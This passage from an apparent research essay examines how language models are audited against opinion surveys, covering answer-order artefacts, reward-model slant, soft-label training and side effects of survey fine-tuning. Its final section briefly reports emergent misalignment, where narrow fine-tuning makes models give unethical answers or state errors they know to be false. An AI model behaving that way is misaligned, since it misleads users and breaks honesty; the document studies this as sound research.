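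To remove this effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked each question with the answers in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders, and averaged the results. If a model always puts 80% on A, it gives "yes" 80% when "yes" comes first and 20% when it comes second, which averages to 50%. After this correction, base models of every size gave nearly equal probabilities to all the answers. Post-trained models varied more from question to question but were still closer to a uniform guess than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the American population, but was nearer to the census than to a uniform guess on only 6 of the 25 questions.

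As Mongolia's high ranking showed, a model that answers uniformly appears to represent evenly divided groups best. Its forward KL divergence from a group with response distribution $p_g$ over $N$ options is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_g\|u)=\ln N-H(p_g),$$

where $u$ is the uniform distribution and $H(p_g)$ is the group's entropy, which is high when its answers are evenly spread. The direction of the group's opinion does not matter. On a yes/no question, the total variation distance between such a model and a group that splits 55/45 is 0.05. It is 0.30 for a group that splits 80/20, and also 0.30 for one that splits 20/80.

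Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found this pattern in Pew's surveys and the World Values Survey. On the OpinionQA questions, answers are most evenly spread among people with low incomes when comparing income groups, moderates when comparing ideologies, and Protestants and Catholics when comparing religions. They are least evenly spread among widowed people when comparing marital statuses and people aged 65 or over when comparing age groups. Santurkar and colleagues found that the models represented the first set of groups best and the second set worst, so those two findings may not be evidence about the models' opinions.

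The shift towards liberal and educated people is harder to dismiss as an artefact. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that it could be one too, but they could not afford to repeat the opinion surveys with OpenAI's models, in which Santurkar and colleagues had seen the shift. Three large post-trained models from Meta also did not fit the pattern when the answer choices were in their original order. On the census questions, post-training seemed to bring the largest models' answers closer to those of the American population.

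Randomising the order of the answers can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model would choose "yes" over "no" 60% of the time if the answer letters had no effect. If the letter A multiplies an answer's odds by 4, the model chooses "yes" 86% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, an average of 56%. If A multiplies the odds by 99, the average is 50.4%. A nearly even average therefore doesn't prove that the model has no preference, because the effect of the letters may have hidden it. An auditor should still randomise, because a preference that appears in every order is much better evidence than one that appears in only one.

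### Two readings that disagree

An auditor could avoid the answer letters by asking the model to state a distribution. Meister and colleagues compared stated distributions with option probabilities on three sets of opinion questions, after telling the models which group to simulate. GPT-4's stated distributions had an average total variation distance of 0.229 from people's answers. Its option probabilities had an average distance of 0.550, much worse than the 0.363 of a uniform guess. The other models showed a similar difference.

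A simple test suggests why. Meister and colleagues told a model how often a biased coin comes up heads and asked it to simulate a flip. Its next-token probabilities for "heads" and "tails" were far from the figures in the prompt. It came much closer when it instead wrote the percentages or a sequence of 30 flips. The researchers conclude that audits based on option probabilities underestimate how much information models have about human opinion.

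The researchers also asked crowd workers to estimate how each group had answered two of the three sets of questions. The workers' estimates had an average distance of 0.250 from the groups' actual answers, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated distributions. The researchers do not consider this a great success for GPT-4, since people are poor judges of what the other political party thinks.

The very concentrated option probabilities in this study are consistent with the nearly uniform ones that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. If a model puts 99% on the letter A whichever answer is listed there, its probabilities are concentrated on one answer in any single ordering but uniform across answers when averaged over all orderings.

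Liu and colleagues argue that the distribution a model states measures its knowledge of a group, while its option probabilities measure its own behaviour. When they asked three models to simulate people from 66 countries and regions, stated distributions had alignment scores of 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for option probabilities. The most likely answers from the two methods were about equally close to the most common human answer, so stated distributions scored higher because their spread was closer to that of human answers.

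Their solution is a weighted average of the stated distribution and the option probabilities, with the weight chosen so that the most likely answer usually matches the one in the option probabilities. Across six models, the most likely answers matched on 72% of questions for stated distributions and 96% for the mixture, while the total variation distance from people's answers rose only from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture also moved Mongolia from second place to tenth in one model's country ranking. To check the new rankings, Liu and colleagues compared them with the models' knowledge of everyday life in 11 of the countries. The mixture's scores tracked this knowledge best in 7 of 12 comparisons, which modestly supports the new rankings.

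The mixture is a sensible compromise for a simulator, but an auditor looking for bias has good reason to keep the readings apart. A model might correctly state that 54% of Americans call education spending a top priority and still answer "top priority" every time a user asks for its own view. Its stated distribution would be accurate, and the slant would show only in its own answers. If post-training made the stated distribution less accurate, that would be a different fault, a loss of knowledge about people.

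Option probabilities are only a proxy for what users see, because an assistant normally writes whole sentences. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite evidence that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its free-form ones. Sampling written answers to several wordings of each question is therefore a safer way to learn what an assistant tells people.

### Reward models

Later audits have looked for the slant in other places, such as the reward model that many developers use in post-training. This model learns from human ratings to score answers, and the developer then trains the assistant to give answers that score highly. A slanted reward model could therefore influence every assistant trained with it.

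Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, audited seven open reward models with 493 OpinionQA questions. Elle had each model score every answer to a question and converted the scores $r$ into shares:

$$P(c\mid q)=\frac{\exp r(q,c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp r(q,c')}.$$

How well the shares matched people's answers depended mostly on the reward model. On PRISM, a second dataset of people's feedback on conversations with language models, the overall alignment score ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the reward models ranked the groups in OpinionQA similarly (average rank correlation 0.67). Their rankings agreed most on income groups (0.91) and parties (0.83), and hardly at all on citizenship (0.05). The reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Elle also found that they sometimes favoured stereotypes, though not always the same ones. Instructions in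 the prompt did not remove their biases.

Reward models resemble people with little education, which is odd if post-training makes assistants resemble educated and wealthy people. The seven reward models did not include OpenAI's, which may differ. The ranking might also be an artefact of evenly spread answers. People with incomes below $30,000 ranked near the top, as they would for a model that gave every answer the same score. Ranking the groups by their distance from a uniform guess would show how much of the result this explains.

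### Asian public opinion

Shankar and colleagues compared models with Pew surveys in Asia and concluded that the models consistently misrepresent opinions about religion. GPT-4o-Mini had an alignment score of 90.2% on religious questions and 95.2% on others, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89.9% and 94.6%.

Religion stands out less in the detailed results. GPT-4o-Mini scored lower on questions about characteristics such as age and income (88.8%) than on religion, and Gemini scored slightly lower on a mixed group of other non-religious questions (89.5%) than on religion. On the Jensen-Shannon measure, both models' answers were slightly closer to people's on religious questions than on the rest.

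Asking in a local language reduced the Jensen-Shannon distance between three open models' answers and people's. The largest improvement was for Google's Gemma 3 in Sri Lanka, from 0.47 in English to 0.32 in Sinhala. Llama 3.2 did badly in Taiwan in both languages, with 0.88 in English and 0.81 in Chinese, yet its Wasserstein-based alignment score was an excellent 0.95. The distance and the alignment score can hardly describe the same answers, and probably come from different sets of questions. A Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.81 means that at least about two-thirds of the model's answers would have to change to match people's. Even if each of those answers were only one step away on a five-point scale, the alignment score would be below 0.84.

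Shankar and colleagues attribute the gaps to English-centred training text and to post-training that amplifies its biases. That is plausible, but they tested no base models, so they cannot separate the effect of the text from that of post-training.

### Finding the stage responsible

Separating the effects of the training stages requires versions of a model from before and after each stage, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) points out that most developers do not release these. Results from one model may also not apply to another. In the OLMo 2 family, the stage that narrowed the range of outputs most was training on example answers for the 7-billion-parameter model and preference training for the 13-billion-parameter model.

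*The One-Word Census* (2026) compares saved versions of several open models, using requests such as "Pick a word" instead of opinion questions. In 56% to 68% of 96 categories, the base models' top-ranked answer was already the most common one among 105 other models, compared with 17% by chance. Training on example answers did not increase that share, but in the largest model it made these answers more probable, strengthening preferences that were already there. By contrast, the largest base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts, while the version trained on example answers chose it in 27 of 198, more often than any other word. Later training stages reduced its share to 2%.

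The study also warns that a base model continues a text instead of answering a question. Some of the change in the first stage therefore comes from the model learning to answer questions at all.

Post-training can appear to shift a model's politics when it only makes the model more certain of the answer it already gave most often. Suppose a base model splits 55/45 in favour of a policy, while liberals split 70/30 and conservatives 40/60. The model's total variation distance from each group is 0.15. If post-training moves the model to 95/5, its distance becomes 0.25 from liberals and 0.55 from conservatives. The model now looks liberal, though its most common answer has not changed. An auditor can check for this by adjusting the temperature of both versions until their answers are equally concentrated, then comparing them with the groups again. The added certainty still matters to users, who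 now hear the same opinion 19 times out of 20.

Researchers who can train a model themselves can test for added bias more cleanly by controlling the earlier training stages, which an outsider cannot do with a commercial assistant. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used balanced data in the stages before the last one, so in most cases the model had no strong preference for either of two groups when the last stage began. Any strong preference that appeared afterwards must then have come mainly from that stage.

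### Telling the causes apart

A gap between a model and a survey has at least five possible causes, and each calls for a different check.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The way the auditor reads the model | The gap shrinks or reverses when the auditor changes the answer order, the wording or the type of reading |
| The original training text | The base model already has the same lean |
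| Post-training | The lean appears or grows between saved versions by more than the noise floor, even when their answers are equally concentrated |
| An error in the survey | Another survey, or a record of what people did, disagrees with the reported answers |
| The model is right and people are wrong | Reliable public evidence supports the model's answer |

The checks work best on open models and on questions with documented answers. With a closed assistant, an outsider can rule out a faulty measurement but cannot tell the effect of the pretraining text from that of post-training. Even when the base model is available, it may favor certain answer letters so strongly that its preferences are hidden, and then no one can tell whether post-training created a lean or only made it visible.

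Even with every version of a model available, it can be unclear whether a gap from human answers is a bias added in training. GlobalOpinionQA includes a question about whether men make better business executives than women. Suppose a model disagrees more strongly after post-training and moves away from the answers in many countries. The developer may have added a slant, or the respondents may be mistaken, since the claim is partly factual. Some respondents may also have hidden their real view from the interviewer, which would make the true gap larger or smaller than the measured one. The change might even be deliberate. Anthropic trained the model in the study by Durmus and colleagues partly on principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which affirms the equal rights of men and women. Comparing versions would show when the model's answer changed, but someone who accepts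 those principles would consider the change a correction rather than a bias.

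## When human answers make a model more accurate on questions that have an answer

If a model disagrees with people because it is right, training it to agree with them makes it less accurate. Yet researchers have for years used disagreement among human annotators to improve image and text classifiers. They train on soft labels, which give the share of annotators who chose each category, instead of the usual hard labels, which give only the majority's choice. Soft-label training minimises the same cross-entropy as survey training, so it can teach a mistake just as efficiently. Whether it improves accuracy depends on why the annotators disagree.

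### What the split adds

In one sentence pair from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels per example, the first sentence describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached. Annotators judged whether it follows that "the person is falling to safety with the parachute". Three of the five original annotators said yes and two said it might or might not be true, so the official label became "follows". *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* collected answers from 100 more people, and 50 gave each answer.

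Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90% to "follows" and 10% to "might or might not". Training on the hard label raises the probability of "follows" towards 100%, while training on the soft label lowers it towards 50%. Both labels rule out "contradicts", which nobody chose. Only the soft label reflects that careful readers can defend either of the other two answers, probably because people glide for sport as well as to escape danger.

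Asking more people can also change the majority. Another pair describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the first five annotators thought it followed that she was listening to music, but 93 of the next 100 did not. The majority label changed for 25% of the 1,514 disputed pairs from one source dataset and 32% of the 1,599 from another. Much of this could be chance, because if 60% of all readers would choose an answer, most of a random five will reject it 32% of the time.

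Soft labels from many annotators can help by correcting wrong hard labels and by showing how ambiguous an example is. An experiment that compares soft labels with the old hard labels measures the combined effect.

### The early evidence

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 human judgements of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as "cat" and "truck". They called the resulting dataset, which has about 50 judgements per image, CIFAR-10H. They then trained eight types of image classifier on either the official labels or the share of people who chose each category for an image, and tested both versions on new pictures.

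Average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 83.5% to 84.5%. On a test set chosen to be less like CIFAR-10, where a zebra counted as a horse and a gazelle as a deer, it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Cross-entropy against the correct labels improved much more, falling by 29% on the first test and 38% on the second, because the models trained on soft labels were far less confident when they were wrong. They were also harder to fool with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a classifier fail. Peterson and colleagues suggest that human confusions contain information about which things look alike, so a model can learn more from a picture that some people label "dog" and others "cat" than from the label "cat" alone.

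ChaosNLI, published a year later, showed that models trained on hard labels predicted human disagreement poorly. Their accuracy was about 90% on pairs where people mostly agreed, but only about 50% on the most disputed ones. On disputed pairs from one of the source datasets, all nine models were slightly further from the human split, by Jensen-Shannon distance, than a uniform guess was. Neither more accurate models nor larger ones were consistently closer to the human split.

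Baan and colleagues used ChaosNLI to show that even a perfect match with the human split looks poorly calibrated against majority labels. To see how well a model could realistically do, they also drew 20 of the 100 human votes on each pair and used the split in that sample to predict the full split. RoBERTa's errors reached far higher levels than the errors of these small human samples. Rescaling RoBERTa's probabilities reduced the number of pairs with very large errors, but also the number it matched almost exactly.

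### Language models and newer experiments

Later experiments mostly confirm that soft labels bring a model's probabilities closer to people's. The effect on accuracy is smaller and less reliable.

In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge sentence pairs, news summaries and chatbot answers. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) kept existing text and image models fixed and trained a small classifier on their output. In both studies, "accuracy" means agreement with the majority label.

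| Task | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL divergence, hard labels | KL divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (SNLI), Qwen | 92.6% | 93.0% | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI), Qwen | 89.2% | 89.0% | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Ratings of summaries, Qwen | 45.8% | 46.6% | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Preferences between chatbot answers, Qwen | 63.0% | 63.6% | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Disputed sentence pairs (ChaosNLI), small classifier | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.37 | 0.32 |
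| Politeness ratings, small classifier | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Disputed CIFAR-10H images, small classifier | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Accuracy clearly improved only on ChaosNLI, the text dataset with the most annotators per example. Singh and colleagues found no significant difference for politeness or images. They report an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but that is the figure for images alone, and the reductions in their table average about 20%.

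Human labels did make Qwen much more accurate. Before this training, it agreed with the majority on 83.1% of the SNLI pairs. Hard labels raised that to 92.6%, and the full split added only 0.4 points. Llama's results were similar, with the split adding 0 to 2.2 points. Some of the gain from the split may have come from how Chen and colleagues deliberately distorted the human splits during training, so that the model would not depend on a handful of votes. Without the distortion, Llama's gain of 1.9 points on summaries disappeared.

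In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had 480 people relabel pictures of handwritten digits, about six per picture, to separate the benefit of the split in annotators' answers from the benefit of corrected labels. They trained small image classifiers on the old labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. One set of pictures came from MNIST, a collection of real handwriting. The other contained artificial blends of two digits, labeled by a model, and people disagreed with about a third of those labels.

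On blends whose new labels were unanimous, correcting the labels raised the best classifier's accuracy from 77.7% to 92.5%, and switching to soft labels raised it further to 96.5%. Without a separate test of the corrected labels, the whole gain of almost 19 points would have seemed to come from soft labels. On disputed blends, each step added 4.4 points. On MNIST, where few labels needed correcting, the gain was small and came almost entirely from soft labels.

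MNIST is especially useful here because its answer key, the digit the writer meant to write, doesn't depend on the annotators. On disputed digits, classifiers trained on soft labels were 1.2 to 2.3 percentage points more accurate against that key than classifiers trained on the key itself. That gap is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence that training on people's uncertainty improves accuracy more than training on the correct answers. Soft labels improved the match to human uncertainty much more clearly. For the best classifier, the KL divergence on disputed digits fell from 1.66 with majority labels to 0.67 with soft labels. Pavlovic and colleagues warn that these results may not carry over to language.

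Other work suggests that the details of the training method matter less than having several answers for each example. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, compared 14 methods on six text datasets, using a small and a large language model. Two of the simplest methods, training on soft labels and repeating each example once for every annotator's answer, did best in most cases. The second may be better when each example has only a few votes. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) reports that, on CIFAR-10H, training on individual votes beat soft labels when votes were scarce and equalled them when the full split was available.

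Human labels can also make up for a model's smaller size. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), small models trained on large numbers of human labels predicted disagreement about emotions better than prompted large language models did. On some other datasets, the large models did better than the small ones without using any human labels. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) found that more detail from annotators did not automatically improve an emotion classifier.

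### When the majority is right

Most of these tasks have no answer key other than the annotators. For a question with an independent answer, the case for trusting a crowd is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each of 101 people is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}p^k(1-p)^{101-k}.$$

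When each person has probability $p=0.6$ of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, because individual mistakes largely cancel. For $p=0.4$ the figure is about 2%, far worse than a single person, and adding more people lowers it further. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) points out that Condorcet's theorem already implies this failure.

The theorem also needs the errors to be independent, or at least, as *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) puts it, not highly correlated. If all 101 people rely on the same newspaper, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right only 60% of the time. Even if the correlation between any two people's errors is only 0.1, a majority of the 101 is about as accurate as a majority of nine independent people, which is right about 73% of the time.

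One picture in CIFAR-10H is officially labeled a deer, but 33 people called it a dog, 13 a deer and 4 a horse. The people who answered "dog" did so independently, and they made the same mistake because they were looking at the same misleading picture. People also come to share misconceptions about the world when they learn from the same outdated lessons or alarming news stories.

Even when the majority is right, the split may be the wrong target. Suppose 61 people say yes and 40 say no, each is right 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and nothing else favours either answer. Each vote for yes multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote for no divides them by the same amount. The odds that yes is correct are then

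$$1.5^{\,61-40}\approx 5{,}000 \text{ to } 1.$$

When people split 61 to 40 in favor of yes on a factual question, a model that learns to say yes with 60% confidence is calibrated to people but far too unsure of the fact. It should learn the majority answer with near certainty. If the same split came from an ambiguous sentence, about 60% confidence would be right and near certainty would be a mistake.

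### Asking people what others will say

When most people are wrong, a well-informed minority may still know the answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to use that knowledge without knowing who the informed people are. They ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of what share of people will give each answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" one.

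Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and historic city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but many of them realise others will get it wrong. If 65% say yes and the average prediction for yes is 75%, then "no" gets 35% of the vote instead of the expected 25%, so the method correctly returns "no".

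To see why this can work, imagine that 65% of people would say yes if the true answer were no, and 85% if it were yes. People know these rates but not which situation they are in. Someone who thinks yes is true with probability $c$ will predict a yes vote of

$$(1-c)\times 65\%+c\times 85\%.$$

Someone who thinks both answers equally likely predicts that 75% of people will vote yes, and anyone who is unsure predicts between 65% and 85%. The actual yes vote is 65% if the truth is no, which is below all these predictions, and 85% if the truth is yes, which is above them. A majority votes yes in both cases, so the votes alone could not settle the question. The argument requires that an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false, and that people have a reasonable idea of how others would vote.

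Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, and 48% fewer on state capitals. It also helped with expensive art, which experts usually undervalue because most works are cheap. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time.

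On general knowledge, the reduction in errors was only 14%. For 81% of those questions, people's average prediction of how many others would say yes was between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. Predictions so close to an even split contain little information. Aurelien Baillon, an economist quoted in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, notes that if people guess 50/50, the method returns the majority answer. If 65% say yes and the average prediction is 50%, "yes" is the surprisingly popular answer, whether or not it is true.

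The method can also overturn a correct majority. Suppose 92% of people say that astronauts landed on the Moon, but the average prediction is 96% because most people underestimate how many doubters there are. The surprisingly popular answer is then that the landings never happened. Prelec and colleagues guarantee only that the method selects the answer that best fits the respondents' evidence, given certain assumptions about how people reason. That answer may be false if the evidence is misleading. On controversial topics, respondents could also lie about their predictions to help one side, although the researchers suggest paying people in a way that rewards honesty.

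They did not train a model on the results. A developer who did would use the surprisingly popular answer as a hard label, since the original split of answers still contains the majority's mistake. An ordinary survey is not enough for this, because it doesn't ask people to predict each other's answers.

### Which answers can serve as a target

Human answers are a good target for accuracy when people can judge the material in front of them and their mistakes are mostly unrelated to each other. Sentence pairs and clear photographs usually meet both conditions. The full distribution of answers is the better target when the material is ambiguous, but the majority answer is better when one answer is correct and annotators disagree only because some made mistakes.

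Public knowledge questions need more care. When only a narrow majority rejects a conspiracy theory, as with the Eurobarometer claim about viruses, the majority answer is a usable label, but training on the split in answers would teach a model to assign the theory substantial probability. Very few people correctly answered Gapminder's question about girls' schooling, so neither the majority answer nor the split is a usable target for accuracy, and a larger survey would only measure the misconception more precisely.

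A 60/40 split may reflect an ambiguous sentence, independent slips or a common myth, and a developer can't tell which from the split alone. A practical check is to give the same people some similar questions with documented answers. People did worse than random guessing on Gapminder's twelve questions, which is a strong reason not to use their answers to similar questions as labels. This check costs little compared with labelling a whole training set. It works less well where nobody has documented the answers to similar questions, and in those cases agreement among annotators is poor evidence that they are right.

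## What training on survey answers does to a model's knowledge and honesty

Even if a developer leaves out every survey question that the public tends to get wrong, training on the remaining opinion questions could affect a model's answers about chemistry or law. Few researchers have measured such side effects, and they have mostly tested small models. Their results are hard to interpret because a model's test score can fall without the model losing any knowledge.

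### Opinions and a game show

Standard forward KL training cut Llama-3.2-1B's average distance from the public's answers to new OpinionQA questions from 0.22 to 0.13. To look for side effects, Jo then tested the model on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge with 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics. The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer.

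In almost all of the 15 randomly chosen subjects for which Jo shows results, the trained model got fewer questions right than the original and spread its probability more evenly over the answer letters. Jo's explanation is that both tests use letters as answers, so training the model on letters for opinion questions disrupted its choice of letters elsewhere. Consistent with this explanation, the trained and untrained models gave similar written replies when Jo asked eight open questions 100 times each. But only two of the eight, about the capital of France and the scientific method, tested factual knowledge, and Jo admits it is unclear how to test the explanation rigorously.

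The explanation is also incomplete. Flattening a distribution, as a higher temperature does, leaves the top answer the same, so it cannot lower accuracy by itself. Training must have changed which letter was most probable. Perhaps the model learned which letters survey respondents tend to choose. On the education question, 88% of adults chose A or B and only 4% chose D, whereas in a knowledge test D is right about as often as A. Reversing the order of the answers in half the training examples would remove any such pattern. Asking the MMLU questions without letters would show whether the model had lost knowledge or only become worse at picking letters.

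Jo also trained the original model on about 870 questions from Family Feud, an American game show in which contestants guess how a panel of 100 people answered a question. For example, when the show asked for something people read besides books, 49 panellists said magazines, 43 newspapers and 4 road signs. After this training, the model's MMLU scores all rose. Jo suggests that Family Feud is closer to general knowledge than opinion polls are, and that training on its short written answers doesn't interfere with choosing a letter on multiple-choice questions. The second explanation is plausible, but it is harder to see how knowing that people read magazines would help with law or medicine. The polls and Family Feud differ in both format and subject, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

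The Family Feud model became worse at stories and jokes. It left about one story in three unfinished, and told more stories about a girl in a village than the original model did. It usually gave the set-up of a joke without the punchline, such as asking why the bicycle couldn't stand up by itself. The model probably learned to stop early because its training answers were only a few words long and ended with a marker that closes the reply. Its jokes were more varied, though, than those of the original model, which mostly told one kind.

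Training on one topic of opinion also brought models' answers closer to the public's on other topics. Jo divided a larger set of Pew questions into eight topics, trained a model on each and tested it on the others. The match improved for nearly every pair of topics, especially for trust in institutions after training on politics or COVID-19. Part of this improvement probably came from learning that people disagree, whatever the topic, since raising the temperature alone also brings a model's answers closer to the public's.

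These results may not apply to larger models. Centaur, which has roughly 70 times as many parameters as Jo's model, kept its general benchmark scores after training on human choices.

### Ten cultures and the World Values Survey

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a larger model in *From Surveys to Narratives*. For each of ten cultures, they trained a separate adapter (a small set of added parameters) on World Values Survey answers from one or two countries. The training data represented each culture's average opinion, so this was not distributional matching. By the researchers' own figures, the average MMLU score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 45.4 to 42.8, although they write at one point that this model improved.

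The decline is probably real, since 16 of the 20 adapters scored below the untrained model, but individual scores were erratic. The researchers trained two adapters for each culture, one on English text and one on text in the culture's own language. Both United States adapters should therefore have used English text, yet one scored 42.8 and the other 49.2. This gap is more than twice the average loss, so differences between individual cultures' scores mean little.

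The researchers then added Wikipedia articles about each culture and NormAd to the survey data. NormAd is a collection of social norms with short stories that illustrate them, such as one about a guest who texts a friend before visiting. The table gives the average scores for three models. C-DIST measures how distinct the adapters are.

| Training data | Llama, MMLU | Llama, unreadable MMLU answers | Llama, C-DIST | Gemma, MMLU | Qwen, MMLU |
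|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 0% | not applicable | not reported | not reported |
| Survey | 42.8 | 0% | 0.76 | 45.3 | 68.3 |
| Norms | 19.6 | 72.3% | 0.85 | 8.1 | 65.6 |
| Survey and norms | 50.4 | 0% | 0.89 | 55.2 | 67.5 |
| Survey, norms and Wikipedia | 52.6 | 0% | 0.76 | 64.9 | 67.3 |

Training on norms without survey data led to very low scores for Llama and Gemma, largely because the models stopped answering in the required form. The researchers' code found no answer letter in 72% of Llama's replies and recorded each as "A". Adding survey data made every answer readable again, possibly because that data is in question-and-answer form.

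Unreadable answers cannot explain the fall from 45.4 to 42.8, because there were none before or after survey training. But a model can give readable answers and still score badly for reasons other than ignorance. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) measured an MMLU accuracy of 68.4 for a Llama 3.1 model of the same size with no further training. Adilazuarda and colleagues used F1 scores rather than accuracy, but 45.4 still probably understates what their model knew.

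The gains from adding norms also suggest that test scores can change without a change in knowledge. Llama and Gemma had low scores after survey training and improved a good deal when norms were added, while Qwen, which already scored 68.3, did not improve. Descriptions of etiquette contain little chemistry or mathematics, so they more likely helped the models take the test than taught them the answers. The small loss from survey training could equally be a loss of test-taking ability rather than knowledge.

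Instruction-following explains less of the results on the researchers' other task, which was mainly to detect offensive language in ten languages. After survey training, base Llama's score rose from 23.8 to 27.2, which Adilazuarda and colleagues attribute to a drop in invalid answers from 20% to 15%. The instruction-tuned version had a larger drop in invalid answers, from 21% to 11%, but its score fell from 30.0 to 28.0, so its valid answers probably became less accurate.

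### Did the cultures become less distinct?

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that survey training makes cultures more alike and that adding norms keeps them distinct. They reason that an adapter that has learned something specifically Korean should judge Korean texts better than the other nine adapters do. If $M_{j,i}$ is the score of culture $j$'s adapter on culture $i$'s texts, their measure for $n$ cultures is

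$$\text{C-DIST}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}.$$

C-DIST is 1 if no other adapter beats a culture's own adapter on that culture's texts. Ten identical adapters would also score 1, because they would all tie, so C-DIST cannot show whether the adapters have become alike. A low score means only that some adapters did better than a culture's own adapter on that culture's texts.

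With survey data alone, the Spanish adapter, trained on answers from Argentina and Mexico, did best on eight of the ten cultures' texts, including the Arabic and Turkish ones. Only the Chinese and Spanish adapters were best on their own culture's texts. Adding norms to the survey data raised C-DIST from 0.76 to 0.89, but then only the Spanish adapter was best on its own culture's texts. The score rose because the adapters performed more alike, which most people would not call cultural distinctiveness.

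The survey adapters seem to have learned little specific to a culture, much as the country's name made little difference in Cao and colleagues' trained model. But the experiment does not show that survey training made the model treat different cultures more alike.

### The cost of any further training

Fine-tuning on any kind of data, not just survey answers, may cause some loss of knowledge. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports that five language models did best after fine-tuning on 240 examples. More examples often made their answers worse, regardless of how well the models already knew the material. A fair test of survey training therefore needs a control model fine-tuned on the same amount of non-survey data.

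Nie and colleagues trained three models on survey-style questions and found smaller losses than these warnings might suggest. In the 16,000 examples, the model rated how much a statement motivates its actions on a scale from 1 to 6. The target ratings were the model's own, except that the researchers changed every rating for one value, such as security or achievement, to 1. MMLU scores fell by an average of 1.3 to 2.3 points. Because the ratings did not come from people, the experiment tests the survey format rather than the content of human answers.

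However, the training did change moral judgements outside the survey. The researchers tested this with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In one, the writer had recently escaped debt and refused to lend a struggling friend a large sum. A model that places less value on security should be less likely to side with the writer. Across the values with enough posts to test, the models' judgements moved in the expected direction by an average of 5 to 19 points on the researchers' scale, although training against conformity had no such effect. The comparison models were trained on the same prompts with unchanged ratings, so the survey format alone cannot explain the shift.

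A developer who trains an assistant on a population's value ratings should therefore expect the training to affect the assistant's advice. Some developers would want this, but they would need to test the advice as well as the assistant's survey answers.

### Training a model to sound human

In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) studied a different kind of human-likeness by training five small models to present themselves as having feelings and a will of their own. An unmodified copy of each model scored replies to training questions such as "Do you fear death?" from 0 to 10 for how strongly they suggested inner experience. The researchers rewarded high scores in one condition and low scores in the other, and ran each condition five times per model, for 50 training runs in total.

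The human-like models scored 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points lower on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, in all five cases, and the differences were larger than the variation between runs. But Ishikawa and colleagues compared them only with models trained to sound like machines, not with the original models. The results therefore don't establish that human-like training lowered truthfulness, because training a model to sound like a machine might instead have raised it.

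Other tests gave mixed results. The human-like models gave slightly more correct answers than the machine-like ones when a user offered an opinion along with a trivia question. On a test of social bias, the human-like models were more accurate when the text contained the information they needed, but less accurate when it was ambiguous. Ishikawa and colleagues interpret the lower accuracy on ambiguous text as a human tendency to fill gaps with imagination.

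None of this training used survey answers, and a model can match a population's opinions without claiming to fear death. The study is relevant here only because it shows that training one human trait into a model can change how it answers factual questions, though the change in this case was slight.

### Answers that contradict what a model knows

Training a model on a popular error can teach it to repeat the error even when it has learned the correct answer. Such a model is dishonest in a limited but measurable sense. Recent experiments suggest that this conflict between what the model has learned and what it writes may do more damage than the errors themselves.

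The experiments build on the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on examples of a narrow fault, such as insecure code, can make it give unethical answers to unrelated questions. It may, for example, express disturbing views or recommend something illegal. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that training on bad examples from a narrow field can also make models dishonest more generally.

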